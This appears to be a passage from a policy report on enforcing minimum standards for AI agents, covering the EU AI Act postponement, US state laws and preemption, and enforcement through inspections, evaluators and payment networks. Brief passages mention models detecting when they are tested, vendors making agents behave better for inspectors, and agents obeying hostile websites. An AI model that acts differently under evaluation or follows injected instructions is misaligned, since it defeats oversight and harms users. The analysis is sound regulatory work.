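A standard can slip even when breaches are visible. The Commission, for example, announced its departure from the Basel timetable in a press release. Detection matters most when the violator is hiding from its own government, as the Chinese foam makers were, or when someone is ready to act on what inspectors find.

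Governments have enforced common minimum standards more successfully by controlling access to ports and airports than by licensing foreign banks, although a foreign bank needs permission to open in New York just as an airline needs permission to land there. The difference is that small, routine penalties on individual firms are easier to keep imposing. Detaining one substandard ship offends hardly anybody, while shutting out a large country's banks over a disputed risk weight could start a trade war and disrupt lending at home.

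Penalties on outsiders worked against countries less powerful than the ones imposing them. The tax rules had the best-designed penalty of the five, because it took effect without anyone having to prove a violation or agree on a punishment. The countries imposing it still backed down when the United States threatened to retaliate.

The fund that helped countries pay to phase out CFCs was important because China and India could have built large CFC industries outside the treaty. Shipping and aviation standards have lasted without a fund of that size. Money helps when a country that must take part cannot easily afford to comply, but it would not have settled the American objection to the minimum tax, which was about who may tax American companies.

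Common minimum standards do not always need American support. The Maritime Labour Convention works without it, because ships under the American flag carry little of the world's trade and most ships need ports in Europe or Asia. American support matters more in banking and corporate tax, where American firms are among the main competitors and other governments fear putting their own firms at a disadvantage if the United States does not apply the same rules. AI agents are closer to banking and tax in this respect.

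### Failures that few people remember

The World Health Organization's 2010 code on recruiting health workers asks rich countries not to drain poorer ones of doctors and nurses. The code is voluntary, and hospitals that ignore it can hire nurses sooner. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that, four years after the code's adoption, most of the informed people questioned in four rich countries said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Responses after eleven months had been similar.

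*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 best, to avoid judging treaties by the famous ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms tended to have better results, and *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) recommends using these mechanisms more widely.

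The ozone treaty and port inspection belong to two of the fields with poor records, so they are probably exceptions rather than a guide to how a new agreement would fare. The average for finance is no reassurance about Basel either, because a standard can work for decades and then slip. The review can include only treaties that somebody has studied, and, as with ILO conventions, governments may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply.

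In earlier work, Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen add a condition missing from the table. They think an agreement needs organised supporters with the resources to keep pressing for it, as well as incentives and a way to secure compliance. The study of the health workers' code uses their work to explain why the code failed. Seafarers' unions press for the Maritime Labour Convention, and producers of substitutes had a commercial reason to press for the CFC ban. Stricter bank capital had many supporters just after 2008, when taxpayers had paid to rescue banks. Fewer voters think about it now, but banks have continued to lobby.

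## Are governments lowering AI rules to compete?

The EU has said that it postponed some bank rules because of foreign competition. Governments have also postponed or tried to block AI rules, but their reasons are harder to establish. A delay is part of a race to the bottom only if weaker rules elsewhere prompted it. There are too few AI laws for statistical tests, so the evidence has to come from what lawmakers wrote, when they acted and which rules they left alone.

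### Which duties reach an agent

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and lighter transparency duties on some others. General-purpose models have separate rules.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its provider intends it for a listed use, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan.

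Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. A company cannot avoid these duties by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

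The EU's AI Act sets an autonomy standard for agents that screen job applicants, but not for most of what consumer agents do. Shopping, for example, is not a listed high-risk use, so the Act does not require an agent to ask before it buys a pair of shoes. European payment law separately requires customers to authenticate many online payments, but it does not cover sending emails or deleting files.

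The same agent could do both jobs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

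If the vendor excludes recruitment and an employer uses the agent for it anyway, the employer can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore advises vendors to ask what customers will use an agent for, rather than whether the technology is high-risk. The employer may struggle to meet these duties because it did not build the agent and may know little about how it fails.

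Two other sets of duties apply to general-purpose agents. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In Europe, the Toronto buyer who waited for a pickup that Muse had arranged would have had a right to know he was negotiating with software. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, these risks include cyberattacks and loss of control, and developers test a model as part of an agent with tools as well as by asking it questions.

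Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the high-risk duties suit agents even where they apply. A provider must declare how accurate its system is, but accuracy can only be measured where there is a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce public housing has to balance need, fairness and local policy, so nobody can score each decision as correct or incorrect. They also consider the oversight rules a poor fit for systems designed to work mostly without people.

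### What the EU postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Duty | Agents affected | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Those that deal directly with people | August 2026 | No change |
| Mark AI-generated content | Those that produce text, images, sound or video | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale; no change for others |
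| Human oversight and other high-risk duties | Those intended for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| The same duties in regulated products | Those that are safety components, for instance in medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Those built on the most capable models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | No change |

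The delay can last longer than the table shows. If a provider has a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling that design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. If two companies sell identical hiring agents, and one launches in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, only the second has to comply from the start. This rewards launching early, though the exemption may be short because agents change often.

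The regulation also loosened some duties permanently. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software which only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. Some providers have less to register in a public database.

Other changes made the law stricter. The EU banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider and model developer belong to the same corporate group, which probably includes Dots and Muse. A single European regulator will so supervise the largest agent vendors, which avoids the kind of backlog that built up in Ireland under the data protection law.

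### Unfinished standards or foreign competition?

The Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties.

The record supports the first reason. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the documents in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, that month and were still working on the rest. A company could have tried to comply without the standards, but it would have had to guess what counted as adequate oversight or accuracy and might have had to redo the work later.

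Competitiveness also appears in a passage of the regulation on helping companies whose products fall under two sets of rules. It was more prominent in the politics around the law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness", but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act overregulates and that the EU only gave itself more time.

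A wish to reduce compliance costs is limited evidence of a race to lower standards, because a duty can cost more than it is worth even if every country imposes it. Stronger claims would need evidence that the EU would have kept the original date if American rules had been as strict as its own.

European lawmakers' choice of which duties to postpone is more informative. If they had mainly feared losing to American AI companies, or wanted to please Washington, they would have had good reason to relax the duties on general-purpose models, which fall on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept those duties, and the date from which the Commission could fine the developers. By late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The postponed duties fall on a much wider group, including many European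 companies that make medical devices or recruitment software. Helping these companies could still be a way of competing, but it does not look like an attempt to attract AI laboratories.

Parliament and the member states also chose fixed dates over the Commission's more flexible delay, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, with final dates by which the duties would start regardless. The fixed dates rule out an earlier start, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless the EU changes the law again.

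The unfinished standards probably account for most of the delay, while worry about competitiveness made lawmakers more willing to grant it and to add the permanent cuts. The two causes are hard to separate completely because companies help write the standards, and those that expect heavy costs gain little by finishing them quickly.

### Three states and a stricter bill

American states have mostly tightened their AI rules. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new models and notify the state of serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic supported all three laws. By June 2026, he thought transparency was not enough and wanted federal testing, with the power to block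 dangerous models.

New York's law is similar to California's partly because New York weakened its bill before enacting it. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. New York had no such law before, so even the weakened version raised its standards. Lawmakers may have wanted to spare companies two sets of rules, avoid driving them away, or satisfy their lobbyists, and the outcome is consistent with all three motives.

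This suggests that states can raise standards only so far by copying each other's laws. Once one large state has a law that the industry accepts, companies can ask every other state to copy it, and a state that wants stricter rules has to explain why it needs to be different.

### When a federal rule is also a ceiling

Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December an attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, both efforts lacked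 a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

President Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from those states. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. Republicans also disagreed among themselves, because some Republican-led states were writing their own technology rules and their governors wanted to keep them (Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*).

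Unlike ordinary preemption, a moratorium suspends the states' authority without necessarily putting a federal law in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). Federal law can also set a minimum and let states go further, as the Clean Air Act does.

California's law generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's gives them 72 hours. If Congress adopted California's deadline, the federal rule would generally give developers more time than New York's does.

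| Federal law | Deadline in California | Deadline in New York | Deadline in a state with no AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum only | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Minimum and ceiling | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Moratorium without a federal rule | None | None | None |

A federal rule that is both a minimum and a ceiling raises standards in states without a law and lowers them in states with a stricter one. Whether it improves safety overall depends on how strict it is and how easily Congress or a regulator can tighten it later. The draft bill attributed to Anthropic took this approach, while Amodei's November proposal was closer to the first row of the table.

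OpenAI's June 2026 framework would also have set both a minimum and a ceiling. It asked Congress to copy the common parts of the three state laws, add a mandatory federal evaluation before release, and then stop states from regulating "the same frontier safety risks". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that preempting state laws before federal evaluations are ready could leave developers under neither system for years. Congress can override state laws in a day, but nobody has yet agreed on how to measure some of the risks the evaluators would have to assess, such as loss of control. The evaluators also could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it.

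A bipartisan draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would apply to laws on the development of AI, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

Such wording affects which state laws can apply to agents. A state law requiring approval before an agent spends money governs how people use a product, so it might survive a ban on state rules about AI development or frontier risks. A moratorium on all state AI regulation would probably block it. Khan expects years of lawsuits over the boundary between frontier safety and consumer protection unless Congress defines it precisely.

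A government can want uniform national rules without wanting weak ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has rarely preempted a whole field of technology policy, and that differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify it. Preemption also requires a national market in which uniform rules are worth more than local choice. Frontier models probably meet that condition, because developers sell the same model in every state. This supports common federal rules, but not a moratorium, which would have made the states uniform by leaving them all without rules.

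### After the 2026 elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They are more favourable to AI regulation, but President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favour a light federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the differences between states.

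By early December 2026 Congress had neither overridden the state laws nor enacted a federal minimum standard. California's SB 53 was already in force, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The failed moratorium is the clearest American example of politicians trying to lower standards because of a foreign rival.

The argument for lowering AI rules to compete may also be wrong. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping safeguards might not last. But, as with labour standards, governments can start a race to lower the rules even if they are mistaken about the benefit.

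### Market access used against a rule

The United States has also tried to weaken other countries' digital rules. Countries that keep those rules risk losing access to the American market. The trade-linked labour clauses use a similar threat to stop countries from breaking labour rules.

In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. That December the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions if the EU kept digital rules that he considered discriminatory. He named the French AI developer Mistral as one of the companies that could suffer.

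A threat like this can work even if the other government values its rule. Suppose a rule prevents €2 billion of harm a year, and the United States threatens tariffs that would cost the country's exporters €10 billion. If the government sees a 30% chance of tariffs if it keeps the rule, the expected loss is €3 billion, so it gives up the rule. If it sees a 10% chance, the expected loss is €1 billion, so it keeps the rule. This is the same calculation as the compliance condition, except that the penalty is for protecting people.

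This is coercion more than competition, because such a government is not trying to attract AI companies. Countries that fear losing business to one another can agree on a common minimum, but that agreement will not protect them from a large country outside it unless they also respond together to its tariffs. The exemption of American companies from the global minimum tax shows how hard that is.

It is unclear how much American pressure has affected AI rules in particular. Abiri says the Trump administration has urged allies to deregulate, and Vice President Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. Yet the EU kept its duties for general-purpose models. Canada's tax was also an easier target than a safety rule, because it took money directly from American companies.

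### Britain and China

Britain fits the idea of a race better than the EU does, although it had no AI law to weaken. In July 2024 its new Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the plan partly to align with the Trump administration. If so, this is the kind of regulatory chill that researchers looked for in labour standards, and a comparison of existing laws would miss it.

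China regulates AI more strictly than American talk of a race implies. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. But China softened the 2023 rules before adopting them and exempted systems not offered to the public. Many of its requirements serve censorship, so they are a poor guide to whether China would accept a minimum safety standard. They do show, though, that a country can regulate AI products before release and still compete with the United States.

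### Choosing a rule without moving

Companies can exploit differences in AI rules through regulatory arbitrage, arranging their business so that a more lenient rule applies. *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes governments as competing over AI rules while companies try to influence the outcome. Gaps between countries' rules invite arbitrage, but if each country applies its own rules to everyone who enters its market, companies face fragmented regulation. Groups of countries with similar interests might harmonise their rules to avoid both problems. In Abiri's summary, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predict a largely fragmented system with occasional harmonisation, and warn of a race to the bottom.

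The record to the end of 2026 looks more like the predicted fragmentation of AI rules than the competition to lower them that some warned about. Europe regulates general-purpose models but has postponed its rules for high-risk uses. Three American states have passed transparency laws for frontier developers, and most others have not. There has been some harmonisation, as when New York copied California.

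An agent vendor that wants European customers gains little by moving its headquarters, but it can gain by changing how it describes its product. If it calls its agent a general assistant and excludes hiring as a use in all its documents, it can avoid the duties for high-risk systems, even if it suspects that some customers will use the agent that way. The Commission's draft guidelines make this harder but still let the vendor make the first judgement about whether its agent is high-risk.

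| Change | What happened to the rule | Evidence that foreign rules or rivals were the reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Delayed by 12 to 16 months, with some permanent cuts | Moderate; unfinished standards explain more |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Kept on schedule | None |
| State transparency laws | Spread to three states, with New York's bill weakened on the way | Weak |
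| Federal moratorium | Proposed and defeated | Strong, since supporters cited China |
| British bill on powerful models | Promised and delayed | Moderate, from press reports |
| Canada's digital tax | Withdrawn | Strong, but through an American threat |

Governments have delayed AI rules more than they have raced to lower them. Competition has affected what politicians say and which laws they put off, but it has not led the EU, California, New York or Illinois to repeal their main safety duties for frontier developers. The rules most likely to be delayed have been those that were unfinished or not yet in force, which have fewer defenders and are easier to postpone.

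The EU's motives will be easier to judge in December 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to begin. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, it will no longer be able to give missing standards as the reason. If the duties begin on time but national authorities have too few staff to check compliance, the law will stay the same on paper but companies will face little risk in ignoring it, as happened with labour standards in many countries.

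## How a minimum standard for AI agents could be checked and enforced

An authority with few staff needs rules that take little work to check, a way to find violations, someone who can stop a vendor's sales, and a penalty larger than what the vendor gained by breaking the rules. If any of these is missing, compliance will probably decline, even if every government involved supports the standard.

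### Rules on design, process and outcome

A minimum standard can require a feature of the agent, a procedure its developer must follow, or a result the agent must achieve.

| Kind of rule | Example | How to check it | How a firm could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The agent must get approval before each payment | Buy things through the agent | Ask a vague question, or ask so often that users stop reading |
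| Process | An outside evaluator must test the agent before release | Read the evaluator's report and question its staff | Choose a lenient evaluator, allow it only a few days, or ignore what it finds |
| Outcome | No more than 1 purchase in 10,000 may be unauthorised | Count complaints, refunds and errors in test purchases | Record errors as the user's fault, or make it hard to complain |

The design rule is the easiest to check. If a vendor skips the approval for 5% of purchases, an inspector who makes 100 test purchases has a 99% chance of catching it. The outcome rule needs far more testing. If a vendor makes one unauthorised purchase in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, an inspector would have to make about 3,000 test purchases for a 95% chance of seeing one. Counting incidents does not work for rare catastrophes, because even one is too many.

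To prevent empty compliance, a design rule has to define what counts as approval. The law could require that the user sees the item, the seller and the total price, and gives approval for that purchase only. A regulator could also recruit volunteers, show a wrong item on some of their confirmation screens and count how many notice. If almost nobody does, the screen offers little protection even though it meets the rule.

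A vendor might also make its agent behave better for inspectors. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Inspectors of agents should therefore use ordinary accounts and buy from real shops.

Regulators also need process rules, because some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, can't be seen in the finished product. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, describe two common ways in which certification fails. A company may display the certificate without really adopting the practices, as when a developer files its evaluator's report unread. Or it may adopt the practices without achieving the scheme's aims, as when a developer carefully runs last year's tests on an agent with new abilities. Cihon and colleagues recommend emphasising requirements that keep their value, such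 as ethics training for developers, and updating technical requirements as AI changes. Updating helps with outdated tests, but developers can easily attend a training course without changing what they do.

### Technical standards for agents

Regulators would find these rules easier to write if engineers had already agreed on terms and tests. As of December 2026, most of this work on agents was voluntary, and much of it was about security. In February the US standards agency, NIST, started a programme covering industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). NIST then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October and a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and defences against them in November (NIST,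 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

None of this requires an agent to ask before it pays, but voluntary standards can become binding indirectly. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influence what governments buy and what supervisors expect.

ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, dates from 2023 and applies to organisations. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risk, but not whether a particular agent requests approval. The European standards bodies are writing rules on human oversight for high-risk systems, which don't include most shopping agents.

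In January 2026, Singapore launched what its government called the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy AI agents (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: limits on risk set in advance, meaningful human accountability, technical controls, and user responsibility. Singapore updated the guide in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

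The Singapore framework is voluntary, so it sets a best-practice target rather than a minimum standard. But Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they did not build. A court could use the framework to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### Finding violations

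A vendor has the best record of what its agent did, but also the strongest reason to alter it. A regulator can address this by starting from someone else's records. For example, it could take 1,000 agent purchases from a card network's files and ask the vendor to produce the user's approval for each. A vendor that had not asked for approval would have to forge it. This works only if the card network can tell which payments came from an agent and whose agent it was, so NIST's work on identity matters for enforcement as well as security.

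Companies can also report their own failures. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable ("super intelligence") agents. They recommend that developers monitor their agents, protect the monitors from tampering, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and notify the government. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set.

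By that definition, an agent that buys something because a hostile website told it to has not caused a control incident, since the instruction came from an attacker. The user and the shop suffer the same loss as if the agent had made the purchase without that instruction. A reporting law for consumer agents would need a broader definition.

An incident-reporting system would also need to reward honesty, because a company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than one that doesn't. If the regulator discovers one hidden incident in five, a vendor will report an incident only if discovery would cost it more than five times the sales it would lose by reporting. Employees often know about hidden incidents, so protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of discovery. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that Anthropic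 published in June 2026 includes such protection, penalties for false statements, and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious security incidents.

Outside evaluators can examine what test purchases do not reveal, but developers may pick the most lenient one. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, independently of one another. A developer that can quietly try all five has a 67% chance of getting a pass from at least one, compared with 20% if a regulator assigns the evaluator.

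The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework would prevent this "evaluator shopping" with a system for rating and assigning evaluators, and would bar financial ties between evaluators and developers. The draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress that autumn was weaker, since it let developers pay evaluators and evaluators certify themselves. A government could restore the stricter version by charging developers a levy and paying the evaluators itself. It could also make developers register each evaluation before it starts, so that they could not hide a failed one.

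Models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so tests alone are a weaker basis for certification. Evaluators placed inside a developer can also watch how it uses a model in daily work, and might learn that a team removed a safeguard after the formal tests or that managers overruled a warning. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. A developer could still comply in form only, by showing evaluators its documents but excluding them from meetings where it makes decisions. Evaluators would therefore need the right to attend those meetings and to report to the regulator without the developer's permission.

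### Who can cut an agent off

A foreign vendor may ignore a regulator's order, but its agent depends on other companies that the government may be able to reach.

| Point of control | What it could enforce | How a vendor could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | No computing power for vendors that break the rules | Own its data centres or rent abroad |
| Payment networks | No agent payment without proof of approval | Use bank transfers, cryptocurrency or credit with the shop |
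| App stores | Removal of the agent's app | Offer the agent through a website |
| Public procurement | Government purchases only of agents that comply | Give up government customers |
| Insurance | Higher premiums for careless vendors | Go without cover, unless the law requires it |
| Advanced chips | No chips for developers that break the rules | Stockpile, smuggle or rent chips, or make its own |

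Payment networks are best suited to enforcing a rule on purchases. If a card network declined every agent payment that lacked a signed approval from the user's device, a vendor that skipped the step would immediately lose the sale. The networks have begun to treat agents separately. Mastercard's Agent Pay scheme, announced in 2025, requires agents to register before they can make payments. But a card network cannot stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a file. And because two American companies handle most card payments outside China, other governments would be relying on firms that answer first to the US government.

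Cloud companies can enforce a standard by cutting off a small vendor, but they can't do this to Google, which runs its agents in its own data centres. Insurance suits frequent, modest losses such as mistaken orders. Insurers need data on past claims to set a price, and none could pay for a catastrophe. Procurement can discourage safeguards as well as encourage them, as when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping limits on how the military could use its models.

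Chips matter more for training than for how a finished agent behaves. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers that could not import these chips had been renting them abroad. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

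This suggests that chips give a government power over developers, but the rule does not enforce safety. A careful Chinese developer faces the same restriction as a careless one, so the rule gives neither a reason to improve. To support a minimum standard, the United States would have to grant licences to developers that met it.

Most of these controls fail once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. In January 2025, apps for the Chinese assistant DeepSeek disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores while Italy's data protection authority was investigating the company. Italians could still download DeepSeek's models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no cloud account that a company could close, and can delete the approval step from the software around the model.

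Some control remains over agents that people build themselves. A home-made agent still has to pay the shop, so a card network can demand proof of approval. The largest models need several expensive chips to run, and many users will rent these from a cloud company, which provides another point of control. A government can also require tests before a model is published, since rules imposed afterwards will have little effect on criminals.

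### How much exclusion has to cost

In the earlier example, each of the two vendors earns 50 in an ordinary year and gains 10 by dropping the confirmation step. Suppose a bloc of countries requires the step and shuts out violators for a year, which costs a vendor a share *m* of its ordinary profit. If the bloc finds half of all violations, exclusion deters the vendor when

0.5 × 50*m* > 10, or *m* > 0.4.

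A vendor that earns half its profit in the bloc expects to lose 12.5 by breaking the rule, so it keeps the step. A vendor that earns only 30% there expects to lose 7.5, so it drops the step.

If sales repeat each year, a vendor gains 10 every year until the bloc catches it, and then loses sales while it is excluded. If the bloc has a chance *p* of catching it each year and excludes it for *n* years, the expected gain is 10/*p* and the loss is 50*mn*, without discounting later profit. For the loss to exceed the expected gain, the share of profit at stake, *m*, must be greater than 0.2/(*pn*).

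| Chance of detection each year | One-year exclusion | Three-year exclusion | Five-year exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| One in five | Never enough | 33% | 20% |
| One in ten | Never enough | 67% | 40% |

Longer exclusions therefore let a smaller bloc deter violations, but they are harder to maintain because customers who rely on the agent will press their governments to let it back in. A short exclusion may also cost more than the table implies, because customers may not return once a rival's agent has learned their habits.

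Exclusion cannot deter a vendor that sells nothing in the bloc, because *m* is then zero. Its agents could still send mistaken orders to the bloc's merchants, or help someone make a pathogen that spreads there.

The calculation also assumes that the vendor gains 10 from its sales worldwide. If it can drop the step in one market at a time, it gains only about 10*m* by breaking the bloc's rule, and the one-year condition becomes 0.5 × 50*m* > 10*m*, which holds however small the bloc is. A small country that inspects well can therefore enforce an approval rule on agents sold within its borders, although a vendor that finds the rule too troublesome may leave. The same country could not enforce a rule on how the vendor trains its model, because breaking that rule saves the vendor money on every sale worldwide and puts only a few of those sales at risk.

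Fines based on worldwide revenue reduce this disadvantage. The June framework that Amodei presented would tie penalties to a developer's global annual revenue and raise them for repeated violations. The rate must be high enough to outweigh the gain from a violation. If the vendor in the example has revenue of 200, a fine of 3%, the EU AI Act's maximum for most violations, comes to 6, which is less than the gain of 10 even if the regulator catches every violation. A fine of 12% comes to 24 and would be enough if the regulator caught half of the violations. A vendor with no assets in the bloc might refuse to pay, so the bloc would still need to threaten exclusion.

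### Certifying countries instead of companies

A single country's market may be too small for the threat of losing access to it to sway a large vendor. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that governments combine their market power through a new International AI Organization. It would certify countries rather than companies, after checking whether each country had put common minimum standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to those countries.

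Each certified country might require three kinds of licence. The first would cover models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and developers would have to describe each project to the regulator before starting it. The second would cover the companies that train such models. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would not be allowed to serve unlicensed developers. The leading models of 2026 are trained with about a thousand times as many operations as the suggested threshold, but Trager and colleagues expected governments to adjust it.

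Governments often leave it to one another to impose penalties, as ILO members largely did with Myanmar. Trager and colleagues' most useful idea is to make certification conditional on restricting trade with uncertified countries. Suppose a member's trade with an uncertified country is worth 3 units a year and its trade with the other members is worth 20. If it ignores the restrictions, it gains 3 but risks losing its certification and the 20 units of trade with other members.

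This depends on the largest markets staying in. If one country accounts for 15 of that 20 and leaves, a member that follows it out keeps 15, while one that stays keeps 5. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave in turn.

The design protects trade secrets better than a system of international inspectors would, because each country's own regulator deals with its companies. Small countries that could not afford one could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The design may also be compatible with trade law. World Trade Organization rules on both goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life and health. A government would have to show that its restriction served that purpose and that no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. This is easier to show when the restriction follows an international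 standard.

Trager and colleagues point to similar arrangements in other fields, though the results there are not strong evidence for certification. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew thousands of times over, but aircraft would have become safer anyway. Compliance with the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, rose from 36% to 76% between 2012 and 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined.

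The import condition would be hard to apply. A customs officer inspecting a washing machine cannot tell whether an uncertified agent wrote its software or did the manufacturer's accounts. Agents sold as online services do not go through customs, so governments would have to enforce the condition through payment networks, app stores and cloud companies.

Governments would also have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions it studied address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore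 be covered in South Korea but not in another jurisdiction.

The most serious obstacle is the United States. If it did not join, the members would have to shut out most of the leading vendors to enforce the standard. The exemption of American companies from the global minimum tax suggests that the members would back down.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

An act of Congress would bind most of those vendors directly. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the outline Amodei published in November.

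| Principle | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Developers write the assessments |
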